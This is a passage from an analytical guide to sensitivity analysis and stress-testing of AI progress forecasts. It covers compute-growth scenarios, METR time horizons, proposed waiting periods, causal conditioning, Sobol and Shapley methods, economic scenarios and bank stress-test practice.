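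To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. The researchers measured the Llama horizons directly, with less care than METR usually takes, and also estimated horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 percent after an adjustment for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

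The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. It also bears only on the first equation. Comparing models with the same algorithms can't show where better algorithms come from, which is the more disputed part of the model.

The slower path follows OpenAI's projection of its computing budget to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and then continues at the 2029–2030 growth rate. Compute per dollar is assumed to keep improving at its past rate. Compute therefore grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

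The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because that horizon is shorter and has further to go when the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later on the old trend arrives one year late, and a milestone due five years later arrives five years late. If γ also declines as models get larger, as the flattening lines suggest it might, the delays are longer still, and the milestone for one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

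These dates are outdated because Whitfill and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time as their baseline. On the trend since 2023, the one-month horizon at 50 percent arrives in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts, so the same compute path would delay it little or not at all. The proportional rule could still hold on a new baseline, but the four-year delay would need to be recalculated.

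### Why compute might grow more slowly

OpenAI's projection is one company's plan, but Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a more general reason in 2025 to expect a slowdown. They argue that lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, gets longer as the necessary investment grows. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

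Longer lead times matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute in one go. They would rather increase it tenfold, see what the resulting products earn and then decide on the next step. If each step takes longer, they see those earnings later and make the next investment later. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it around 2035.

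That five-year delay depends heavily on how the extra time adds up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a delay of under two years. Epoch's delay is longer because the extra time accumulates along the way. In its closing caveats, Epoch treats eight months per tenfold increase, not a year, as the standard case and calls four months plausible. An analyst using the argument should therefore try several values for the time added per tenfold increase.

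Edelman and Ho also list ways they could be wrong. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Even if growth in total compute slows, companies can keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of that compute.

By mid-2026 there was little sign of a slowdown in chip supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. It also notes that local opposition had stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The slower path is still a reasonable variant, but there isn't yet enough evidence to make it the baseline.

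### Does leaving out AI researchers matter?

The second equation includes experimental compute but not human or AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. They consider their model accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration starts.

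Time horizons since 2024 already fit the model badly. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, half the seven months in Whitfill and colleagues' baseline. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, the doubling time for compute would have had to halve too. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the horizon, so it would have had to start growing about 11-fold a year. The world's computing capacity was growing far more slowly than that. A single company can outgrow the total for a while, and new training methods may explain part of the faster horizon growth. But METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster scaling of training compute, which is further evidence that the model fits badly.

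A broken proportion does not prove that AI progress can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if staff and compute stop growing:

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

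To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

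Changing one input at a time shows how fragile this conclusion is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. If research inputs have been growing fivefold a year instead, the threshold rises to about 23 percent. Fivefold growth is also possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

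AI labour could also weaken the effect of a compute slowdown long before progress becomes self-sustaining. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their second equation, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so the added staff offset little of the slowdown, though AI systems might offset much more. With the same parameters, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

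This no longer seems out of reach. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier. If that doubling took four or five months, the gain was growing five- to eightfold a year. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and research as a whole speeds up by less.

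Extra labour also helps only if it can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with two models and got opposite answers. In one, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep progress accelerating without much more compute. The other accounted for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need, and in that model extra labour alone was of almost no use. Until someone settles this, it makes sense to run the slower compute path twice, once with AI labour and once without. Whitfill and colleagues' long delays belong to the run without AI labour.

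### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

An analyst can also compare policies by changing one assumption at a time. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself, and it had delayed one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much each measure would delay AI progress.

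| Change | How often it applies | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay of a pretraining run | Once | 2 to 3 days (for "dangerous capabilities") | Not given |

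The six-week delay is three times as long as the shorter waiting period but has only about a fifth of its effect, probably because it happens once and researchers keep running experiments with existing models in the meantime. The training run can use whatever they discover before it starts. A waiting period applies repeatedly, and each time researchers have to work with an older model for longer. Their next model then arrives later, which delays its help with the one after that. This would also explain why the later milestone slips about twice as far as the earlier one.

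The estimates assume stricter measures than Amodei described. Lifland calls it generous to apply the longer waiting period to every small improvement, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Anthropic also described its 14-day wait as an experiment, while the estimate assumes it lasts throughout takeoff. In the other direction, Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. All the numbers are medians of wide distributions.

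### Takeoff with ten times less compute

Lifland sees more promise in limiting the compute that companies use for AI research. Suppose one company has to cut this compute to a tenth across experiments, automated researchers and final training runs, and hold it there. A second company freezes its compute and staff at the same moment but makes no cut. Because this baseline is already a freeze, the comparison measures only the additional effect of the cut.

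This change is surprisingly hard to model. Several takeoff models, including the AI Futures Model, calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by today's algorithmic efficiency. Cutting that total to a tenth would make the company's AI much weaker overnight, although the company would still have its best AI system. Leaving the total alone would understate the effect of the cut, because each new algorithm would improve training runs that ended years ago without anyone repeating them. The cut would then seem to slow progress by only about half or less.

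The solution is to apply better algorithms only to compute that the company uses from now on. If Q is the effective compute built up so far and T is the training compute used per year, then

dQ/dt = A · T

The growth rate of Q is A · T / Q. It falls to a tenth of its previous value immediately after the cut, then partly recovers because algorithms keep improving while Q barely grows. It levels off once Q grows as fast as A. Algorithms improve more slowly than before the cut, since researchers can run fewer experiments.

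Let N be the factor by which takeoff slows down, and compare the two companies when they reach the same Q. The company with less compute has 10/N times the algorithmic efficiency of the other, because it had to make up for missing compute with better algorithms. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of k, and β again sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, then

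N = k · (10/N)^β, which gives N = (k · 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

When ideas get harder to find only very slowly, β is close to zero and N is close to k. When they get harder to find very quickly, N approaches the full factor of 10. For example, if research effort falls to a quarter and β is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

Simulations with the AI Futures Model, changed to use this equation, gave a median slowdown of about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. A takeoff that would have lasted one year with frozen compute would last about six years with the cut. If the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, the median was about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current speed of algorithmic progress. Another important input, how much research depends on experimental compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The true slowdown is probably somewhat larger, because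 the equation treats training as one continuous run, while some advances require training a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the compute.

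## What if the assumptions move together?

A variant with slower compute growth keeps the other assumptions at their baseline values. In practice, whatever slowed compute growth would probably affect other assumptions too. If customers lose interest in AI, for example, companies will buy fewer chips but also hire fewer researchers. If a government limits chip sales, customers may stay as interested as before. AI progress slows in both cases, but by different amounts.

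### Learning that compute slowed, or slowing it

Let Y be the event that AI reaches some milestone by 2030, and let C be the growth of compute. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates two questions:

P(Y | C = slow) and P(Y | do(C = slow))

The left-hand expression is the probability of Y after learning that compute growth has slowed. Learning this, which is called conditioning, also changes beliefs about whatever could have caused the slowdown. The "do" in the right-hand expression means that somebody sets growth to be slow from outside, which leaves beliefs about the usual causes unchanged.

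Here is an invented example:

| | Strong demand (70% likely) | Weak demand (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that compute growth slows | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of the milestone if compute growth holds up | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of the milestone if compute growth slows | 50% | 20% |

Compute growth has a 38 percent chance of slowing, and there is a 24 percent chance that it slows and demand is also weak. Someone who learns of a slowdown should therefore raise the chance of weak demand from 30 to 63 percent, which gives the milestone a 31 percent chance. If a government imposes the slowdown, it isn't evidence about demand, so the chance of weak demand stays at 30 percent and the milestone has a 41 percent chance.

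The two methods differ even more in how far the chance of the milestone falls from the baseline. If we condition on compute growth, the chance falls from 77 percent when growth holds up to 31 percent when it slows. If we set compute growth directly, the chance falls from 71 to 41 percent. An analyst who used the 46-point drop to estimate the effect of a government limit would overstate it by about half, because 16 of those points come from weak demand.

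Setting an assumption is therefore right for a policy or other deliberate act, and conditioning on it is right for news. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, imposed the waiting periods discussed earlier on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were no longer than this because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But suppose a forecaster learns in 2027 that every leading company has adopted such a wait. The companies may have done so because their newest models alarmed them. Superintelligence might then be closer than the forecaster had thought, despite the wait.

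### One interest-rate path, three results

Macroeconomists faced this problem early, because central banks often ask what will happen if interest rates follow a certain path. Their standard tool is a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables and on random shocks. In *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (1999), Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha showed how to fix the future path of one variable and calculate the full range of outcomes for the others. Their method weights each combination of shocks that could produce the path by how likely it is. It also allows looser conditions, such as rates staying between 3 and 4 percent.

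That is conditioning, and it can mislead anyone who wants to know what a rate rise does. Suppose interest rates r and economic growth y, both measured as deviations from a baseline, follow

r = 0.5d + m

y = d − 0.8m

Here d is a shock to spending, with a standard deviation of 2, and m is a surprise decision by the central bank, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If interest rates are one point above the baseline, the most likely explanation is d = 1.6 and m = 0.2, so the conditional forecast puts growth 1.4 points above its baseline. But the same interest-rate path could also result from the central bank's decision alone (m = 1 and d = 0), which would lower growth by 0.8 points, or from spending alone, which would raise it by 2 points.

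Juan Antolín-Díaz, Ivan Petrella and Juan Rubio-Ramírez dealt with this in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (2021). In their method, the analyst fixes a path and states which shocks cause it, while the remaining shocks keep their usual distribution. They applied it to central banks' promises about future interest rates and to stress tests of bank profits. Unlike Waggoner and Zha's forecasts, which need only the correlations in past data, this method requires a theory of which shocks do what, and economists disagree about such theories.

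The slower compute path in the previous section also needs a stated cause. OpenAI could end up on it because investors withdraw, because chip factories take too long to build or because a war cuts off supplies. A usable assumption would be "compute growth slows because factories take longer to build". If the scenario includes only "compute growth slows", readers have to supply a cause themselves, and they may choose different ones.

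### Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate

The AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report and responded by conditioning its AI Futures Model on that figure. Each run of the model draws a value for every uncertain parameter and then simulates the years ahead. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone at which human researchers become unnecessary, is February 2027.

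That is at least five months earlier than the group's simple extrapolation of research taste, partly because further automation speeds up research in the filtered runs. These runs also usually start from better research taste. In the median case, AI in September 2026 already chose experiments as well as a median human researcher. That value came from the filtering, since runs with good research taste are more likely to reach a 1.7-fold speed-up and pass the filter. If the group had only multiplied the current pace by 1.7 and left research taste at its old value, it would have missed this change in research taste.

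It then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The predicted date moved later because this condition removed many of the steepest runs. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the runs that met only the November condition had typically risen even faster, from a lower starting point.

A rough calculation of such an effect uses only the part of the speed-up above 1, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does when it extrapolates programmers' productivity. This excess grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling every 3.3 months. If it had been 0.1 in May, it would have doubled every 2.1 months. If the milestone required an excess of 5, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would arrive about nine months after November at the slower rate and about six months after November at the faster one. Zvi makes the same point about exponentials in general, that small changes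 in how fast they accelerate can dramatically change the date.

An exact filter also relies too heavily on an uncertain measurement. Suppose 70 percent of runs have a speed-up of 1.2, 26 percent have 1.4 and 4 percent have 1.7. Suppose also an estimate like METR's is ten times as likely when the true speed-up is 1.7 as when it is 1.2, and two and a half times as likely as when it is 1.4. If the analyst weights the runs by these likelihoods instead of discarding any, the runs at 1.7 get only about a fifth of the weight, and the runs at 1.4 get almost half. The resulting date would be later than with an exact filter.

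A speed-up this large was very unlikely under the model, so the runs that survived the filter have unusual parameter values. If the real cause was something missing from the model, those values are wrong, and so are the runs' projections for later years. The group sensibly treated the filtered model as one method among several.

### What one-at-a-time runs miss

Even when assumptions don't influence each other, their effects may not simply add up. In the previous section's example, slowing the doubling time from 131 to 200 days delays the one-month time horizon by 8.6 months, and halving the starting horizon from 12 to 6 hours delays it by 4.3 months. The sum is 12.9 months, but making both changes causes a delay of 15.2 months. The 2.3-month interaction arises because the lower starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes 69 days longer at the slower pace.

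This interaction is modest, but others can account for the whole effect. Suppose AI developers buy chips from two suppliers, either of which could meet all their needs. Losing one supplier causes no delay, but losing both stops progress. A tornado chart would show two bars of zero length, and a reader would conclude that chip supply doesn't matter.

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric version of this criticism in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of two inputs form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of k form a k-dimensional hypercube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never moves more than half a unit away, so all the runs lie inside the largest ball that fits in the hypercube. That ball fills 79 percent of the space with two inputs,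 52 percent with three, under 4 percent with seven, and only 0.25 percent with ten. The rest of the space is in and around the corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once.

The argument shows how much the analyst has left unexplored, but not that anything surprising happens there. If effects are nearly additive, a few runs that vary one input at a time are enough to predict the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. If extreme values are rare and independent, the corners are very unlikely. Neither assumption fits AI forecasts well, because they usually multiply growth rates together and their inputs often share causes.

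### Factorial runs and Sobol indices

The most direct remedy is a factorial design, where the analyst runs every combination of input values. Seven inputs with two values each require 128 runs, compared with eight for a baseline and seven single changes. With three values each, they require 2,187. A fractional design uses a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. With 16 runs, an analyst can separate the individual effects of seven inputs from all the pairwise interactions, but can't separate all of those interactions from one another.

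Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the uncertainty in a result. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ there are two of them:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Sᵢ is the share of the variance in Y that Xᵢ explains by itself. Tᵢ also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ, so a large gap between the two means Xᵢ matters mainly in combination with other inputs. If each of the two chip suppliers has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, and only a double failure causes a delay, each supplier has an S of 9 percent and a T of 91 percent.

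A common method of estimating both indices takes N(k + 2) runs, where k is the number of inputs and N is often around a thousand, so seven inputs need about 9,000 runs. A computer can do this in a moment if the model is one line of arithmetic, but it can take weeks if each run is a large simulation, and nobody can write 9,000 narratives. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a method that needs far fewer runs. It still changes one input at a time but repeats this from different starting points. Ten starting points and seven inputs take 80 runs. If an input's effect varies a lot between starting points, the input either interacts with others or has a curved effect.

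The standard Sobol calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. If weak demand tends to come with slow compute growth, the analyst has to sample the two jointly, and some of the variance can't be assigned to either one alone. Running the model more times can reveal interactions inside it, but not how the inputs are linked in the world.

### From 32 combinations to five

People who write scenarios by judgment can't run thousands of combinations, so they usually choose a few and change many assumptions in each. The British government's foresight team did this in 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the method and includes an updated set of scenarios.

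With advice from more than 70 experts, the team identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It gave each factor two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. A full factorial design would have 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

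Checking pairs saves a lot of work. Five factors with two outcomes each give 40 pairs, and one impossible pair rules out eight of the 32 combinations. But the method can miss a contradiction that appears only when three outcomes occur together. The vote also selected for contrast, so the five remaining combinations are not the five most likely.

For the 2026 update, the team separated job losses from adoption, so that a scenario could have widespread use of AI without mass job losses. It also replaced the pairs of extremes with a scale from 1 to 5. Six factors on that scale can be combined in 15,625 ways, and the team again wrote five scenarios.

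Two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability, and progress slows after 2028 in both. The causes in Slow Burn are limited compute, limits of current AI designs and a shortage of good data, while in Open Frontier conflict between countries disrupts the supply chain. Open Frontier also has freely downloadable models that come much closer to the best closed ones, and malicious use is far more widespread. Because adoption and international cooperation differ too, a minister comparing the two scenarios couldn't tell how much each difference, including the open models, contributed to making the world less safe.

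Linking assumptions also excludes some futures from the scenarios. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. A department wanting to plan for very capable AI that few organisations use would need to write that scenario itself.

### Seven assumptions at once

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the Anthropic paper whose baseline is an economy without AI, bundle their assumptions in a model that anyone can rerun. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI takes over or helps with. Displaced office and professional workers ("cognitive workers" in the paper) then have to look for jobs, mostly in other occupations. Each scenario sets seven values for 2030:

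| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach (m) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of those tasks on which people use AI (d) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Productivity gain per task, in logarithms (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers rather than assisting them | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
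| Effectiveness of job searches outside one's own group of occupations | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model then gives these results for the start of 2030:

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
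| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages of cognitive workers compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages of other workers compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

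Most results grow steadily from left to right, but labour income rises and then falls back. More productive AI raises it, while more automation lowers it, and in the extreme scenario the two effects nearly cancel out, leaving a net change of +0.5%. A reader who saw only that figure might think AI had hardly affected workers.

One assumption in the extreme scenario also works against the others. Employers in growing occupations advertise jobs five times as fast as in the modest scenario, which helps displaced workers find jobs and holds unemployment down. If they advertised only as fast as in the modest scenario, unemployment would presumably be higher than 11.9 percent, so the extreme scenario isn't the worst case for workers even within the paper's own range of values.

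Ordinary people combine these assumptions differently from the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were 0.44 for AI's reach, close to the extreme scenario; 0.40 for adoption, matching the substantial scenario; and 0.47 for the share of AI use that replaces workers, slightly below the modest scenario. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Quite different views about AI can therefore lead to similar GDP gains.

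A footnote reports a run with a combination of assumptions that the three main scenarios leave out. It takes AI's reach, adoption and productivity gain from the substantial scenario, sets automation, new tasks and job searches to their extreme values, and assumes that capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labour income falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Keeping the income of cognitive occupations at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the GDP gains. Labour income rises in all three main scenarios, so interpolating between them would not have predicted this fall.

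### When to bundle, and how to take a bundle apart

Bundling makes sense when the assumptions have a common cause. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an introduction to the paper's online scenario explorer, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI that companies adopt quickly. Self-improvement could plausibly extend AI's reach and raise its productivity at the same time. The model has no mechanism for this, and Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from self-improvement in their assumed productivity values. Changing reach and productivity together therefore represents a causal link that the equations lack, and changing only one would describe a world that is hard to explain.

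A bundle of assumptions is also useful for planning, since a ministry has to cope with everything that happens in a given year, but it is much less useful for finding out which assumption matters. Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* reports an OECD estimate that an AI-driven market crash combined with higher energy prices would lower global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. An investor who worries only about AI can't tell from that total how much of the loss would remain if energy prices stayed normal.

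Changing one assumption at a time, in addition to running the full bundle, can answer such questions. Korinek and colleagues use the same value in every scenario for how easily the supply of capital expands, but they also reran their substantial and extreme scenarios with other values. Going from their lowest value to an unlimited supply raises the GDP gain from 6.4 to 10.0 percent in the substantial scenario and from 21.3 to 43.3 percent in the extreme one. The increase is about six times as large in the extreme scenario, which shows a large interaction between capital supply and the other assumptions.

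The reruns also help explain the mixed run. Compared with no AI, labour income is higher by about 0.8 percent of no-AI GDP in the substantial scenario, lower by about 1.4 percent when slow-growing capital is the only change, and lower by 4.3 percent in the mixed run. Capital supply alone accounts for about 2.2 points of the 5.1-point fall from the substantial scenario to the mixed run. The remaining 2.9 points come from the harsher assumptions about workers and their interaction with scarce capital.

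It helps to change one assumption at a time, adding each to the mild scenario and removing each from the severe one. In the paper's simplified equations, AI raises the economy's productivity by roughly 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is labour's share of income. The formula gives 0.7 percent with the modest values and 14.4 percent with the extreme ones, close to the full model's 0.7 and 13.4 percent. The table breaks down the 13.7 percentage point difference between the formula's two results.

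| Assumption | Change when added to modest | Change when removed from extreme | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's reach (m) | +1.1 | −8.6 | 4.3 |
| Adoption (d) | +1.4 | −9.6 | 4.9 |
| Gain per task (a) | +1.2 | −9.0 | 4.5 |
| Sum of the three | +3.7 | −27.2 | 13.7 |

When each of the three changes is added on its own, their effects sum to only about a quarter of the difference, but when each is removed on its own, they seem to sum to twice the difference. Both columns are correct because the assumptions multiply one another, so each has a larger effect when the others are high. The last column averages each assumption's contribution over the six possible orders of introducing the three changes. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's gains among its members. The entries in this column always add up to the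 whole difference.

Calculating Shapley values for a bundle of seven assumptions requires running all 128 combinations. Adding and removing each assumption once requires 16 runs, including the two full scenarios. If an assumption has about the same effect in both columns, the analyst can usually report one number for it. If the effects differ as much as they do here, the analyst should publish both, because a government that expects slow adoption would otherwise greatly overestimate what more capable AI would add.

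## How severe should a stress test be?

A stress test usually changes several assumptions at once, and the analyst has to decide by how much. The test reveals little if the changes are so mild that almost any conclusion survives, or so extreme that none does. Bank supervisors have had to settle this question in public because their answer affects how much capital banks must hold.

### The Federal Reserve's imaginary recession

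Every year the US Federal Reserve tests whether the country's largest banks could absorb their losses in a deep recession and keep lending. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, investors suddenly become less willing to take risks. Share prices fall 58 percent within three quarters, house prices fall 30 percent, and unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion. Their main capital ratio, roughly shareholders' money as a share of risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, still far above the required minimum of 4.5 percent.

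The Fed set these figures using rules that it applied in draft in 2026 and has since finalised. Under its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing*, unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points. In most cases it must also reach at least 10 percent, and this floor applied in 2026 because a 5-point rise would have reached only 9.5 percent. After a year of rising share prices, the assumed fall in shares is 50 percent plus half of that year's rise, with the addition capped at 10 percentage points. Shares had risen about 16 percent, so the assumed fall was 58 percent. The assumed crash is therefore deeper after a boom and shallower after a slump, when a harsher test might push banks to cut lending further. For several other variables the Fed chooses from a range, and in 2026 it chose values in or near the harshest third.

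The Fed says its scenarios are not forecasts, and even its baseline comes mostly from surveys of outside forecasters. It considered defining the severe scenario by probability, as an outcome with a 5 percent or 1 percent chance, but chose to copy past recessions instead for three reasons. Copying past recessions guarantees a recession of a chosen depth. People also think of bad times more easily in absolute terms, such as 10 percent unemployment, than as distances from a baseline. Finally, an estimate of a scenario's probability depends on the model that produced it, which is a serious problem for AI forecasts too.

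A single scenario can't include every possible disaster, so the Fed aims for one severe enough that banks that pass would also withstand other plausible events causing similar losses. But a scenario can be harsher than another in one respect and milder in another. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but the 2026 scenario had a smaller fall in GDP (4.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent) and a larger fall in share prices. The banks' capital ratio dropped by less than in recent years, partly because interest rates stayed higher and raised projected interest income. An analyst who calls a test "severe" therefore needs to specify which assumptions are severe.

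### Working backwards from failure

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* describes a reverse stress test as assuming a known bad outcome, such as a breach of the capital rules, and then working out what could cause it. For such a breach, the combined capital ratio of the banks in the 2026 test would have to fall by 8.3 percentage points, about five times the drop in the Fed's scenario.

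That doesn't mean a recession five times as deep, since losses can grow disproportionately once conditions are bad enough. The cause can also be a combination of events. The supervisors give the example of high unemployment that causes credit losses, a market disturbance that adds to them and makes funding more expensive, and fraud at the bank itself. A bank might survive any one of these and still fail if all three happened. The method lets the bank postpone estimating how likely these events are, though the supervisors note that failure sometimes turns out to be more likely than the bank had thought.

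### Three ways to choose the severity for AI

An AI stress test also needs a conclusion to test, such as "AI will reach a time horizon of one working year before 2030". A working year here is twelve of METR's 167-hour months. If the horizon keeps growing from 12 hours in February 2026 at its trend rate since 2023, it will be about 69 hours at the start of 2027 and will reach one year 4.86 doublings later, in September 2028. The table shows what happens if progress slows starting in January 2027. The 90th percentiles are the invented ones from the tornado chart.

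| How the analyst chose the severity | Change from January 2027 | One-year horizon | Before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | September 2028 | Yes |
| Precedent | Doubling time returns to its average since 2019 (196.5 days) | August 2029 | Yes |
| Percentile | Doubling time at its 90th percentile (200 days) | August 2029 | Yes |
| Percentile, two inputs | 200 days, plus a six-month pause | February 2030 | No |
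| Breaking point | Doubling time of 225 days, or a 15-month pause | End of December 2029 | Barely |

Scenarios based on precedents are easy to explain, and they are coherent because the events really did happen together. But the record of time horizons starts in 2019 and contains no slump, so the "precedent" in the table is only a return to an average. Banks had a much longer record, yet supervisors point out that many still underestimated the risks of home mortgages for years before the 2007–2009 crisis. Supervisors tell banks to include events they have never experienced.

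Percentiles allow fair comparisons between inputs, but they depend on the accuracy of the distribution used to calculate them. The 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report lay beyond the 95th percentile of its own August model, so an analyst who had tested that percentile would have used too small a speed-up. Combining inputs also changes how extreme a test is. If the two inputs were independent, there would be only a 1 percent chance of both being at or beyond their 90th percentiles, so the fourth row would be a much more extreme test than the third. If one cause could produce both, that chance would be higher and the fourth row less extreme.

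The breaking point needs no distribution. With D for the doubling time in days and P for the length of a pause, the conclusion fails when

4.86 × D + P > 1,096

because there are 1,096 days from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. A six-month pause lowers the longest tolerable doubling time from 225 days to 188, which is shorter than the average since 2019. The old pace or a six-month pause alone would leave the conclusion standing, and the two together would overturn it. It's usually best to find this boundary first, then use precedents and percentiles to judge how close the world might come to it. The calculation still depends on the model, though, and on the uncertain 12-hour starting point.

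### A fall in investment or a loss of chips

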